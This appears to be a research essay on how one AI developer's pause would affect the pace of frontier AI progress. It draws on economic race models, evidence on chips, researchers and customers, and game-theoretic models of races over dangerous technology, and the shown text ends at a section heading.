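In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's hazard rate grows with the time it has spent on research, and both firms work at the same fixed intensity. A firm would make a profit if it were alone, but both would lose money if they raced to the end. The firm that starts slightly earlier stays in, and the other gives up immediately, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good. This is because the leader will be the first to have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower knows it would have to quit at that point, so it has no reason to spend money until then.

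Another of their models lets firms choose their speed. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step at a low cost, or take two steps at more than double that cost. The first to complete all the steps wins. Suppose the prize is 110, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 10. If both firms have eight steps left, both take two steps per period and finish together after four periods. If one drops out, the other slows to one step per period and needs eight periods. The direct effect is zero because the two firms were doing the same work at the same time, but the wait still doubles.

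When a firm is two or more steps ahead, the follower has already given up and the leader is already going slowly, so a promise by the follower to stop changes nothing. If the leader withdraws instead, the follower has a reason to start again. Provided the follower can restart at once, a gap of two steps delays the discovery by two periods, which equals the leader's former lead, as in the pause-or-lead rule.

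A follower one step behind is an in-between case. When the leader has three steps left and the follower has four, in equilibrium the follower gives up with 96 percent probability. The leader still sprints with 78 percent probability, because it would lose a lot if it went slowly and the follower caught up.

Followers stay in the race longer if they can overtake the leader without warning, which economists call leapfrogging. This can happen when research has several stages and a follower makes a lucky preliminary discovery, or when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so that a follower can draw level before the leader responds. As that delay shrinks, followers give up at smaller gaps. A follower's restraint should therefore matter more in a secretive industry, where the follower is still a threat, than in one where everybody can see who is ahead.

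Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result for two competitors. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone, and if the rival affects its behaviour at all, it does so only in the first stage. A firm that wanted to slow such a race by leaving it would therefore have to leave at the very beginning.

### Close races

Followers rarely give up as soon as they fall behind, partly because luck may let them catch up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studies races in which progress is uncertain and competitors respond to each other along the way. In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

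A two-step version of the running example behaves the same way. The prize is still 1, the discount rate 10 percent and the yearly cost h²/2, but a firm now has to complete two steps, each with its own hazard rate. A firm that completes the first step keeps it. As in Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay as they go and the loser gets nothing.

| Steps left | Leader's rate | Follower's rate | Expected wait for the discovery |
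|---|---|---|---|
| Two for both firms | 0.352 | 0.352 | 37 months |
| One for the leader, two for the follower | 0.469 | 0.249 | 20 months |
| One for both firms | 0.696 | 0.696 | 8.6 months |
| One for a firm on its own | 0.358 | – | 33.5 months |
| Two for a firm on its own | 0.272 | – | 78 months |

Suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two, so the expected wait is 20 months. If the follower withdraws, the wait rises to 33.5 months. About six months of the increase come from losing the follower's chances, and the other eight from the leader slowing down because nobody is chasing it.

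If the leader withdraws, the wait rises to 78 months. The follower works slightly harder than before, at 0.272 instead of 0.249, but it has two steps to complete and no competitor. The leader's exit delays the discovery by more than four times as long as the follower's exit does.

A pause by the leader can make the race more intense afterwards. If the follower keeps its pace, it has a 22 percent chance of completing its first step within a year. If it does, both firms would have one step left when the leader returned, and they would sprint. The expected wait for the discovery would then be 8.6 months, down from 20 months just before the pause. This is a drawback for a developer that wants to pause because racing makes firms careless, even if the discovery still comes later than it would have without the pause.

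### When the follower works harder

Leaders in these models work harder partly because they are closer to the prize. Doraszelski finds that the follower works harder when a firm's accumulated knowledge can itself produce the discovery. A leader with a lot of knowledge has a good chance of winning without much new spending, so it can save money in a way the follower can't.

When a firm's hazard rate rises in proportion to its knowledge, the follower outspends the leader at every stage, and the gap closes. In one example, the leader starts with 1.5 times firms' long-run level of knowledge, and the follower starts with none. The follower wins 14 percent of the races that end almost immediately but about 28 percent overall. A leader that is far enough ahead may let its knowledge decline for a while.

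This changes when each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. The follower may then spend less than the leader at first, and try to catch up only once it has built up a fair amount of knowledge. Doraszelski solved the model for hundreds of combinations of assumptions with such increasing returns, and the follower outspent the leader throughout in just 13 percent of them.

If the leader pauses in Doraszelski's model, the pace hardly changes at first. In his main examples knowledge fades at 20 percent a year, so a firm that does no research for a year still has 82 percent of its knowledge. If the hazard rate depends only on knowledge, the firm also keeps 82 percent of its chance of success. As the leader's knowledge shrinks, a follower with little knowledge tends to spend more on research, while one with a lot of knowledge tends to spend less. These reactions are small compared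 with the effect of a firm's own knowledge on its spending, which suggests a pass-through not far from 1 once the leader's knowledge has faded.

If the follower stops, the race may lose its biggest spender. The effect on the hazard rate is smaller than the follower's budget alone would suggest, because the follower has less knowledge to work with. The leader also has less reason to keep up its own research, because the follower's knowledge has stopped growing.

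The assumption that past research can bring success without current research is reasonable for a laboratory with many experiments already running, but less so for one whose knowledge is mostly in its researchers' heads. Doraszelski notes that if past research were useful only in combination with current research, the leader would have more reason to keep spending, and the follower would be less likely to outspend it. In that case, a pause would also immediately reduce the leader's chance of success to zero.

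### Drawing level before moving ahead

A race for one discovery ends when somebody wins it, but most technologies keep improving. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries in which two firms sell competing products and do research to lower their costs. A follower has to catch up with the leader before it can try to move ahead.

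A follower's success therefore doesn't advance the frontier. When the firms are level, either can advance it, so if every firm makes the same effort, the frontier moves twice as fast as when one firm leads. Aghion and colleagues find that this ratio is almost exact when innovations are small, because leaders and level firms then do about the same amount of research.

With very large innovations, a firm that is one step ahead already earns almost all the profit it ever could, so it stops doing research until its rival catches up. Suppose a leader earns 1 a year, while level firms compete away all their profits. Research with a hazard rate of h costs 5h² a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. In the model, level firms each work at a rate of 0.358, so one pulls ahead after 1.4 years on average. The follower then works at a rate of 0.123 and takes about eight years to draw level, during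 which the frontier doesn't move.

In this model, the leader does research only to escape competition from the follower. If the follower gives up research for good, the leader stops too, and the frontier never moves again. The pause-or-lead rule implies that the follower's decision would have no effect, because the rule takes the leader's effort as given.

The example is extreme, and real leaders have other motives. Intel, for instance, had to improve its chips to persuade its own customers to replace their old ones. But the model shows why a firm's current contribution to the frontier can be a poor predictor of what happens when it leaves.

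With three firms, we also have to ask who is left. Suppose two are level at the frontier and the third is behind. If one of the front pair leaves, the other becomes a lone leader with a follower to watch, and at equal efforts the frontier slows to half its speed. If the third firm leaves, the close contest at the front continues. Now suppose one firm leads and two are level behind it. If the leader leaves, the frontier stalls until one of the others reaches it, but after that the two may compete closely and move faster than the old leader did on its own. (The model itself has only two firms, so this is an extension of its logic.)

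Easy imitation makes close contests more common. In the numerical example, the frontier advances every nine and a half years on average. If the follower can also catch up by copying, at a rate of 0.1 a year, the average interval falls to a little over seven years, even though both firms do less research. When copying becomes too easy, progress slows again because neither firm can stay ahead long enough to profit.

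In 2005, Aghion published a related model and data on British companies with Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt. They found that innovation first rose with competition and then fell. They attributed the rise to firms trying to escape close rivals, and the fall to followers that expected little profit from catching up.

### Evidence from disk drives and experiments

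Followers seem to be quite active in practice. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that disk drive makers behind the leader innovated more. The pattern remained after Lerner controlled for technological opportunities, financing constraints and firm turnover, but it was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many entrants. Doraszelski cites similar results for high-end computers, where firms that fell behind the frontier tried to catch up.

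Igami (2013) used data from 1981 to 1998 to study why established disk drive makers adopted new types of drive later than entrants did. He estimated that at least 51 percent of the delay came from the fear of losing sales of their old drives. The established firms were slower even though they had lower costs than entrants and strong reasons to adopt first.

The disk drive industry therefore fits Doraszelski's model better than Harris and Vickers's. Followers didn't give up, so a leader that paused would have faced competitors who were already trying hard to pass it. But some of their innovation only brought them closer to the leader. Neither study included a leader that deliberately stopped, and established firms aren't always leaders.

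Researchers can place people ahead or behind in an experiment and watch what they do. In *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), Daniel Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 theory in the laboratory. Participants who were level invested more near the end, as predicted, but participants in general invested more as they made progress. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only moderately behind. When the gap widened, the race didn't turn into a monopoly.

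The last result counts against models in which a small disadvantage makes a follower quit. If followers keep competing for longer than theory predicts, a follower's decision to stop removes an active competitor more often than those models imply. However, people in a laboratory may enjoy competing, and they aren't risking a company's money.

The evidence for step-by-step innovation is more favourable. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which participants paid for research that could move them up one step. When the researchers strengthened competition by reducing what firms earned while level with a rival, level firms invested more and firms that were behind invested less, both of which match the theory.

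These experiments changed the profits of level firms, not the number of firms. They support the idea that a close rival makes a firm work harder, which is the reason to expect a leader to relax when its closest rival drops out. They don't measure how much the leader would relax.

### Reading leads in AI

*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of whether AI firms face the same incentives as disk drive makers. The company whose drives had the highest storage density could take significant market share from its competitors. An AI developer might gain similarly from having the best model, which would give followers a strong reason to keep going. If followers expected to stay behind however much they spent, the models of races in which followers give up would be more relevant.

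The delay under the pause-or-lead rule also depends on which laboratories stop. The earlier estimate by the think tank IFP put American laboratories about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American laboratory stopped for a year and the Chinese ones kept their pace, the rule would give a delay of a year. If only the leading American laboratory stopped, the relevant lead would be the one it held over the next American laboratory. If that lead were two months, a year's pause would delay the frontier by two months.

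Analysts usually estimate leads from the dates when firms release comparable models. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by four months, but OpenAI could have had a working version well before releasing it, so its lead may have been longer. The lead in the rule is the time a follower needs to catch up after the leader has stopped. A follower that depends on the leader's results may need far longer than the usual gap between releases.

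A steady gap doesn't show that the follower could take over the lead. A follower that copies each advance after four months will always look four months behind, whether or not it could make the next advance itself. Likewise, the gap between the best freely available models and the best models overall shows how quickly capabilities spread, but it is weak evidence of how fast the frontier would move without the leading firms.

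Frequent changes of leader are just as ambiguous. Suppose two developers each release a model every six months, three months apart, and each release is the best in the world until the next. If both are independently following the same path and one stops, the best available model is at most three months later than it would have been. If each new model instead adds one improvement to the other developer's last model, progress slows to half its pace when one stops. Benchmark scores would look the same in both cases until one developer stopped, so it would be more useful to know which methods each had taken from the other.

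## New entrants, and the staff, chips and customers set free

The models so far assume that when one of the three firms leaves, no new firm joins. But a less crowded race may attract another firm. The departing firm also no longer needs its engineers and chips, and its customers may look for another supplier. So rivals could end up doing more research even if they had no reason to work harder.

### Replacement by a new firm

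Under free entry, new firms join a race as long as they expect to profit from it. In Loury's model, each additional firm lowers every firm's expected profit. If firms join until that profit is zero and one then leaves, joining becomes profitable again and an identical newcomer takes its place. In the long run, the pace returns to where it was and the pass-through is zero, however much research the departing firm did.

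In Loury's model, profits reach zero only if research becomes more productive as a small laboratory grows. That condition also keeps the number of firms finite. If the first dollar of research is always the most productive, a tiny laboratory can make a small profit, and the model sets no limit to the number of firms.

A set-up cost also limits entry. *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation* (Hunt, 2001) models a series of patent races in which each firm pays once to set up a laboratory. The winner of each race earns a profit and does no research until somebody makes the next patentable discovery. Other firms enter until being one of the researchers is worth exactly the set-up cost. When the first winner stops doing research, one more firm enters, so the model includes a small example of a new entrant replacing a firm that holds back.

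Suppose a patent earns $160 million a year, a laboratory costs $200 million to set up, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Every discovery is patentable, and a firm that averages h discoveries a year spends h²/2 billion dollars a year on research. Under Hunt's formulas, three firms would average 0.2 discoveries a year each, or one every 20 months between them. If one leaves and nobody replaces it, the other two raise their rates to 0.234 because a patent now lasts longer and is worth more, but the average interval still grows to about 26 months. A newcomer that paid the $200 million would just break even. That is enough for it to enter in this model, and its entry would return the interval to 20 months.

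If the cost of a new laboratory had since risen to $250 million, nobody would replace the departing firm. The other two would carry on, since they have already paid for their laboratories. An industry can therefore contain more firms than would enter it today, and an exit from such an industry has a lasting effect.

A newcomer also needs time to get going. In the simplest example, with three firms at a rate of 0.2 and no reactions, a replacement that takes a year to start raises the expected wait from 20 months to 23, as a one-year pause would. If it takes three years, the expected wait is 27 months, not much shorter than the 30 months with no replacement.

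### Could a newcomer replace a leading AI developer?

A new entrant is likely to replace a firm that holds back if a laboratory is cheap to set up relative to the prize, quick to build, and able to get the necessary know-how. A frontier AI laboratory is expensive relative to the prize and slow to build.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A newcomer wouldn't have to match that at once, but it would need a great deal of money before it had any customers. Renting chips avoids the wait for a new data centre, but it is also difficult. The cloud company CoreWeave has begun asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.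 The start-up Arcee had secured capital and computing power from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

Know-how is easier to get. Hunt assumes every firm can copy each discovery at no cost, so newcomers start level with existing firms. AI developers learn a lot from each other, but a firm that relies on copying may be slow to take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calibrates a model of competition between two countries and assumes that a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads to it. In that calibration, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts.

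A new company therefore seems unlikely to replace a leading developer within a year or two. A firm that already has the chips and is close to the frontier is a more plausible replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had expanded from more than 200,000 AI processors to 555,000 and was aiming for a million. But xAI was expanding anyway, so only the growth made possible by the leading developer's exit would count as replacement.

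In theory, existing firms can replace all of the lost research. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, find that total research can be independent of the number of firms. Suppose firms can run any number of independent projects, and if two firms succeed, price competition leaves neither with a profit. An extra project then wins the prize only if it succeeds and all the others fail. If each project has a 20 percent chance of success and costs a tenth of the prize, a fourth project is worth running, because the chance that it alone succeeds is 0.8³ × 0.2, or 10.2 percent. A fifth isn't, because that chance falls to 8.2 percent. The industry runs four projects whether it has two firms or four, so if a firm with one project leaves, another firm will add one.

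In that example, an extra project costs a firm no more than its first. An AI developer can expand at that cost only if it can find the researchers, chips and electricity.

### Where the inputs go

When a firm stops buying an input, the price tends to fall. Suppliers then produce less, and other buyers take more. Total use falls only by as much as suppliers cut production.

Let s be the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which production falls when the price falls by 1 percent. Let d be the size of the other buyers' demand elasticity, which is the percentage by which their purchases rise. If the price falls by x percent, production falls by sx percent and the others buy dx percent more. Together these make up the departing firm's former purchases, so the share of its cut that survives as lower total use is

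sx/(sx + dx) = s/(s + d).

Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* reaches the same result from the slopes of the supply and demand curves. The result is exact only for small cuts.

If s is 0.5 and d is 1, a third of the cut survives. For example, if a firm that bought 3 percent of all chips stops buying them, the price falls by 2 percent, production falls by 1 percent, and other buyers take 2 percent more. If the firm had bought a third of all chips, the other buyers would make up only two thirds of the market, so they would offset less of the cut and about 43 percent of it would survive.

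If suppliers can't change their output at all, s is zero and other buyers take everything the firm gives up. *Heart of Darkness* (David and Hall, 2000) models this case for researchers, with government and private employers sharing a fixed number of them. Suppose three firms each spend $100 million a year on 300 researchers in total, so each researcher earns $1 million. If one firm stops and the other two keep their budgets, pay falls to $667,000 and each remaining firm has 150 researchers instead of 100.

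Even then, the pace of research can change, because the rivals may use the inputs better or worse than the departing firm. The table starts with three independent firms, each with a rate of 0.2, and an expected wait of 20 months. It assumes that the two rivals are the only other buyers and, except in the last row, that a firm's hazard rate is proportional to its inputs.

| What happens to the inputs of the firm that stops | Total hazard rate | Expected wait |
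|---|---|---|
| Rivals get none of them | 0.40 | 30 months |
| Rivals get two thirds | 0.53 | 22.5 months |
| Rivals get all of them | 0.60 | 20 months |
| Rivals get all of them but use them 20 percent less well | 0.56 | 21.4 months |
| Rivals get all of them, but research costs rise as h²/2 | 0.49 | 24.5 months |

In the last row, every researcher is still at work, but larger firms get less out of each one. So restraint can still have an effect even when supply is fixed.

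It can also speed up the race. In the earlier example of duplicated work, each of three firms put half its effort into the same standard line of research, and the total rate was 0.6. If the rivals hired all the departing firm's staff and put them to work on ideas nobody else was trying, the total rate would rise to 0.75 and the wait would fall from 20 months to 16.

### What happens to scientists' pay

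The best-known evidence that research inputs are hard to expand comes from government spending. Most research money pays salaries, and in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argues that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Using American wage data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for defence specialists such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research this spending produces may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

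Higher pay also affects firms that get no government money. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on research funding, quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that must pay their engineers more because the government is also hiring. Civil and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such pay rise.

If these findings also hold in reverse, pay in a speciality should fall when a big employer of its researchers stops, and other employers should hire more of them. They may not, because firms are often reluctant to cut pay, and Goolsbee studied changes in government budgets, not a firm leaving a race.

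However, in a later study of OECD countries and French firms, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to 4.3 percent more privately funded research. The private increase came from more research jobs as well as higher pay. If less public research also means less private research, a firm's exit could shrink its rivals' research too. The study's result is compatible with the earlier finding if the supply of researchers is nearly fixed at first and grows later, because the study related private research to earlier government spending.

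David and Hall explain why the supply of scientists might be slow to shrink after a boom. Scientists take years to train, and those who trained during the boom remain available after the employer that caused it cuts back. A developer that spends years training researchers and then closes therefore leaves its rivals with more people to hire than if it had never existed.

### Shortages in 2026

The supply of advanced chips to AI developers is currently close to fixed. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, reports that analysts expect supply to meet about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027, with most new factories opening in 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix, the largest producer, expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030,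 SK Hynix says*. SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, but rental prices also suggest that chips are scarce. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an investment firm's figures showing that even six-year-old Nvidia chips cost more to rent in October 2026 than in January.

In a shortage like this, chip makers would have no reason to produce fewer chips if a developer left the race. Its chips would go to the next customer in the queue, though that customer might not be in the race. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, reports that one unit of high-bandwidth memory uses as much factory capacity as about three units of ordinary memory. If an AI developer cancelled its orders, some of that capacity could go to making memory for laptops. However, AI customers are less sensitive to price, and memory makers have been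 serving them first.

Power supply and grid constraints are also among the reasons computing capacity is short, according to an analyst at the research firm Omdia in Broadband Breakfast's article. A working data centre with a grid connection would therefore be worth more to a rival than the same number of uninstalled chips.

The shortage could end before a long pause does. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that memory makers may later have too much capacity. If chips were plentiful, rivals could already buy as many as they wanted, so a pausing firm's unused chips would make little difference to them.

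Experienced researchers are scarce too. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern AI who had left to start a company. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. One famous researcher isn't much evidence about the rest, but his case suggests that good researchers are mobile and care about access to chips.

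### Customers and investors

Customers can move even faster than researchers. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that the head of the software company Retool preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept failing. If a developer closed, all its customers would have to switch, and their payments would help fund its rivals' research.

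But these customers also need chips. Suppose they pay $10 billion a year and serving them costs $6 billion, mostly for computing power. The rivals gain $4 billion a year to spend on research, but if they can't get more chips, they have to serve the new customers with chips they could have used for research. They might instead raise prices and turn some customers away. OpenAI has closed its video app Sora, partly to move computing power to coding and business products. An exit therefore helps rivals most if they take over both the customers and the chips.

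Investors who would have funded the departing firm may also turn to its rivals. This matters less if the rivals can already raise what they need. OpenAI's chief financial officer has said that the company is giving up projects because it lacks computing power, which suggests that chips limited it more than money did. Investors could also put their money into other fields, and some might take the exit as a sign that the whole field is a bad investment.

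### Keeping the staff and chips

A firm can stop advancing the frontier and still leave its rivals nothing to take over, by using its researchers and chips for other work, such as safety research or serving customers. The first row of the table above shows this case, with an expected wait of 30 months. The firm also has to keep taking delivery of new chips, because a cancelled order frees chips for somebody else, just as a sale does.

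Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that chip commitments as large as Anthropic's will keep companies from slowing down, because investors have bet on speed. But a firm must honour these commitments whatever it uses the chips for, so moving them from research to other work costs only the difference between what the research would have earned and what the other work earns. When chips are scarce, serving more customers pays well, at least while the firm's existing models remain attractive. Safety research brings in less, and idle chips bring in nothing. Renting the chips to a rival might cost the firm least, but it would defeat the purpose of slowing down.

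A large stock of chips also makes it easier for a firm to catch up after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose computing power keeps growing while it pauses. Suppose this power doubles every year, and the laboratory would reach some goal after 24 months without pausing. If it pauses for six months after the first year, it resumes with more chips than it had when it stopped and reaches the goal after about 27 months, a delay of just over three months. This matters little for a firm that never resumes. In a pause like the one Irving defends, where the firm may resume, keeping the chips protects its position but shortens the delay.

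Staff are harder to keep than chips because they can leave. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post about voluntary pauses, warns that researchers who work on frontier models may join competitors if their own laboratory pauses. These researchers tend to have high status, valuable inside knowledge and considerable influence over their colleagues. The post suggests giving them early notice, other projects or even several years of paid leave. One commenter adds that laboratories should pay staff mainly in money, since a pause would greatly reduce the value of shares in future profits. Another suggests assigning every employee a backup role in advance, to take up if a pause begins.

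Much of the workforce might not need a new role. Another commenter points out that the people who keep the servers running can do so whatever the servers are used for. The commenter adds that software companies move staff between very different teams all the time, and thinks they could do the same with even their biggest teams, though that would be unusual. Frontier researchers' work would have to change more. Some of their safety research could also improve the models' capabilities, so the firm would still advance the frontier a little.

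Losing some staff to rivals wouldn't cancel the effect of stopping. In the three-firm example, if a quarter of the firm's research capacity moves to rivals and is equally productive there, the total rate is 0.45 and the expected wait is about 27 months. If half moves, the wait is 24 months, still four months longer than if the firm had carried on. The rivals would probably gain less than this, because the firm has kept its chips and its former researchers would have to share their new employers' chips.

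## Shared danger, and pauses meant to be copied

In the races so far, a discovery could leave the losers worse off, but the winner generally gained from it. Some AI developers think their technology could harm everyone, including whoever builds it first. If so, rivals would have their own reasons to stop, and a firm that pauses might hope they will pause too.

### What danger does to the pace

A danger to everyone doesn't necessarily slow a race much, because a harm that falls equally on the winner and the losers doesn't change how much better it is to win than to lose.

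In the running example, firms pay as they go. Suppose the discovery now also harms every firm by 1 unit, whichever firm makes it. Winning is then worth 0 instead of 1, and losing is worth −1 instead of 0.

| Firms in the race | Expected wait without the harm | Expected wait with the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.9 months | 5.3 months |
| Two | 8.6 months | 10 months |
| One | 33.5 months | No discovery |

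Three firms race almost as hard as before for a discovery that benefits none of them. But if only two are left and one stops, the other stops too, so the pass-through of that exit is 2. The remaining firm no longer fears being beaten and has nothing to gain by winning.

A complete halt is also an equilibrium with two or three firms, because no firm has a reason to start if nobody else is doing research. But it is fragile. If a firm suspects its only rival of working at a rate of 0.01 a year, its best response is to work at 0.07. The rival's best response to that is 0.24, and the two end up at 0.6 each. For the halt to last, both firms must believe that the technology is dangerous, and each must be confident that the other has stopped.

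### Trading safety for speed

Competition can also make firms less careful. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would be safe. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so giving up 0.1 of safety helps a team as much as gaining 0.1 of capability. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team wins safely. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing.

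Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower would choose just under 0.3 and win, because it has nothing to lose by taking the risk. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which is its lead divided by the enmity. The winning AI then has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win.

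Armstrong and his co-authors find that extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can all make a disaster more likely. The table shows the chance of disaster under their assumptions when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.6.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 70% | 80% |
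| Everybody knows every team's capability | 80% | 85% |

With more teams, the best two tend to be closer in capability. If capabilities are public, teams in a close race know it is close, and the leader gives up almost all its safety. Teams that can't tell how close the race is choose an intermediate level of safety.

If the leader in the model's two-team example insists on perfect safety, the follower wins but only has to cut its own safety to just under 0.8. The chance of a safe outcome rises from 20 to almost 80 percent, although the leader gets nothing. If the leader leaves the race, the follower has no reason to cut safety at all.

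That result depends on the assumption that all teams dislike a disaster equally. If the follower didn't believe in the danger, the leader's restraint would let a careless team win. The model also leaves out when the AI is built, so it can show how dangerous the winning AI is but not whether restraint delays it.

### After the first firm has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how far two firms push a dangerous technology before they stop. Both advance at the same fixed speed, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The yearly risk of a disaster that ends all profits rises as the frontier advances. This risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

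After one firm stops, the other keeps going as long as the rate at which further progress raises its profit exceeds the rate at which it risks losing everything. As its lead grows, further progress wins it fewer new customers while the risk rises, so eventually it stops too. It stops sooner if the first firm stopped early.

The next table uses one of their examples, in which firms compete for market share and each firm's share depends on its lead. If one unit of time is a year, the disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about 50% a year.

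| First firm stops after | Second firm stops after | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.9 years | 44% |
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 54% |
| 2 years | 2.8 years | 64% |
| 3 years | 3.3 years | 74% |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 78% |

If one firm never starts, the other continues alone for almost two years, but the chance of disaster falls from 78 to 44 percent. So an early stop can reduce the danger even though the other firm doesn't copy it right away.

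After about three and a half years, the second firm would stop as soon as the first did. Both firms know this, so neither has to fear being left behind if it stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier never passes this point if firms see each other's decisions immediately.

But a firm interested only in profit may not want to stop before the ceiling. In the equilibrium they compute for this example, one firm has to stop first and can choose when. It waits until the ceiling, and both stop together. It would stop earlier only if market shares depended much more strongly on who was ahead.

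The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the technology stayed dangerous after everyone had stopped, firms would respond to how fast the risk was growing instead of how high it was. A severe but constant risk wouldn't stop them, because stopping wouldn't get rid of it.

This model predicts how far the technology goes. The frontier moves at the same speed until the last firm stops, so a firm that stops first doesn't slow it down.

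### Two kinds of race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields. In the model, a state that pauses keeps developing AI, but more slowly and with safety first, so it can still win. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

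A safe win is worth 1. The outcome depends on four other quantities:

- the capability gap between the two states
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where a loser gets nothing
- the cost of losing control of the AI, which both states bear and which can exceed the value of winning
- the uncertainty about the technology, which makes it less certain that the more capable state will win.

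Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model). If losing control is as bad as a safe win is good, the model gives the following payoffs, with the row state's payoff first.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **Race** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be better off if both paused, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

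If losing control costs four times as much as a safe win is worth, the payoffs change.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **Race** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

Now each state does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will pause if it is sure enough that the other will.

If one state visibly and permanently pauses before the other chooses, this can lead the other to pause only in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other state gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing, so it races, and the state that paused gets 0.06 instead of the 0.28 it would get if both raced. In the assurance game, the other state gets 0.20 by racing and 0.50 by pausing, so it pauses, and both get 0.50 instead of the −0.18 they would get if both raced. If neither state can see the other's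 choice, pausing in the assurance game makes sense only if the other has at least a 31 percent chance of pausing.

With these numbers, the states are in an assurance game if the harm from losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9. If the harm is greater, each pauses even if the other races.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a case they call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and the penalty for losing control is 2. The leader prefers to pause even though the follower won't, and it still wins 62 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is just under 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced. The leader's pause makes everyone safer even though the follower doesn't copy it, much as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

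A follower becomes harder to persuade to pause as it falls further behind. If the states are level, each will match the other's pause once the harm from losing control exceeds 1.6. In the subversion example, the follower does so only above 3.6. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, uses this model to criticise a September 2026 essay on slowing AI by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The essay calls on the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China, partly through chip controls, but in the model a wider lead makes China less willing to pause.

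Are the United States and China in an assurance game? Roussel and colleagues argue that they may be getting closer to one, because experts, governments and the public increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. But the model depends on what decision-makers believe. Within 72 hours of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express, the American president had called fear of AI a "hoax". (The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.)

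The winner's advantage matters too. If it were 0.7 instead of 1, equally capable states would match a pause once the cost exceeded about 0.8. Persuading a rival that it would do fairly well after losing could help as much as persuading it of the danger. The states choose only once, though, so the model describes risk but not pace.

### Pauses that end if nobody follows

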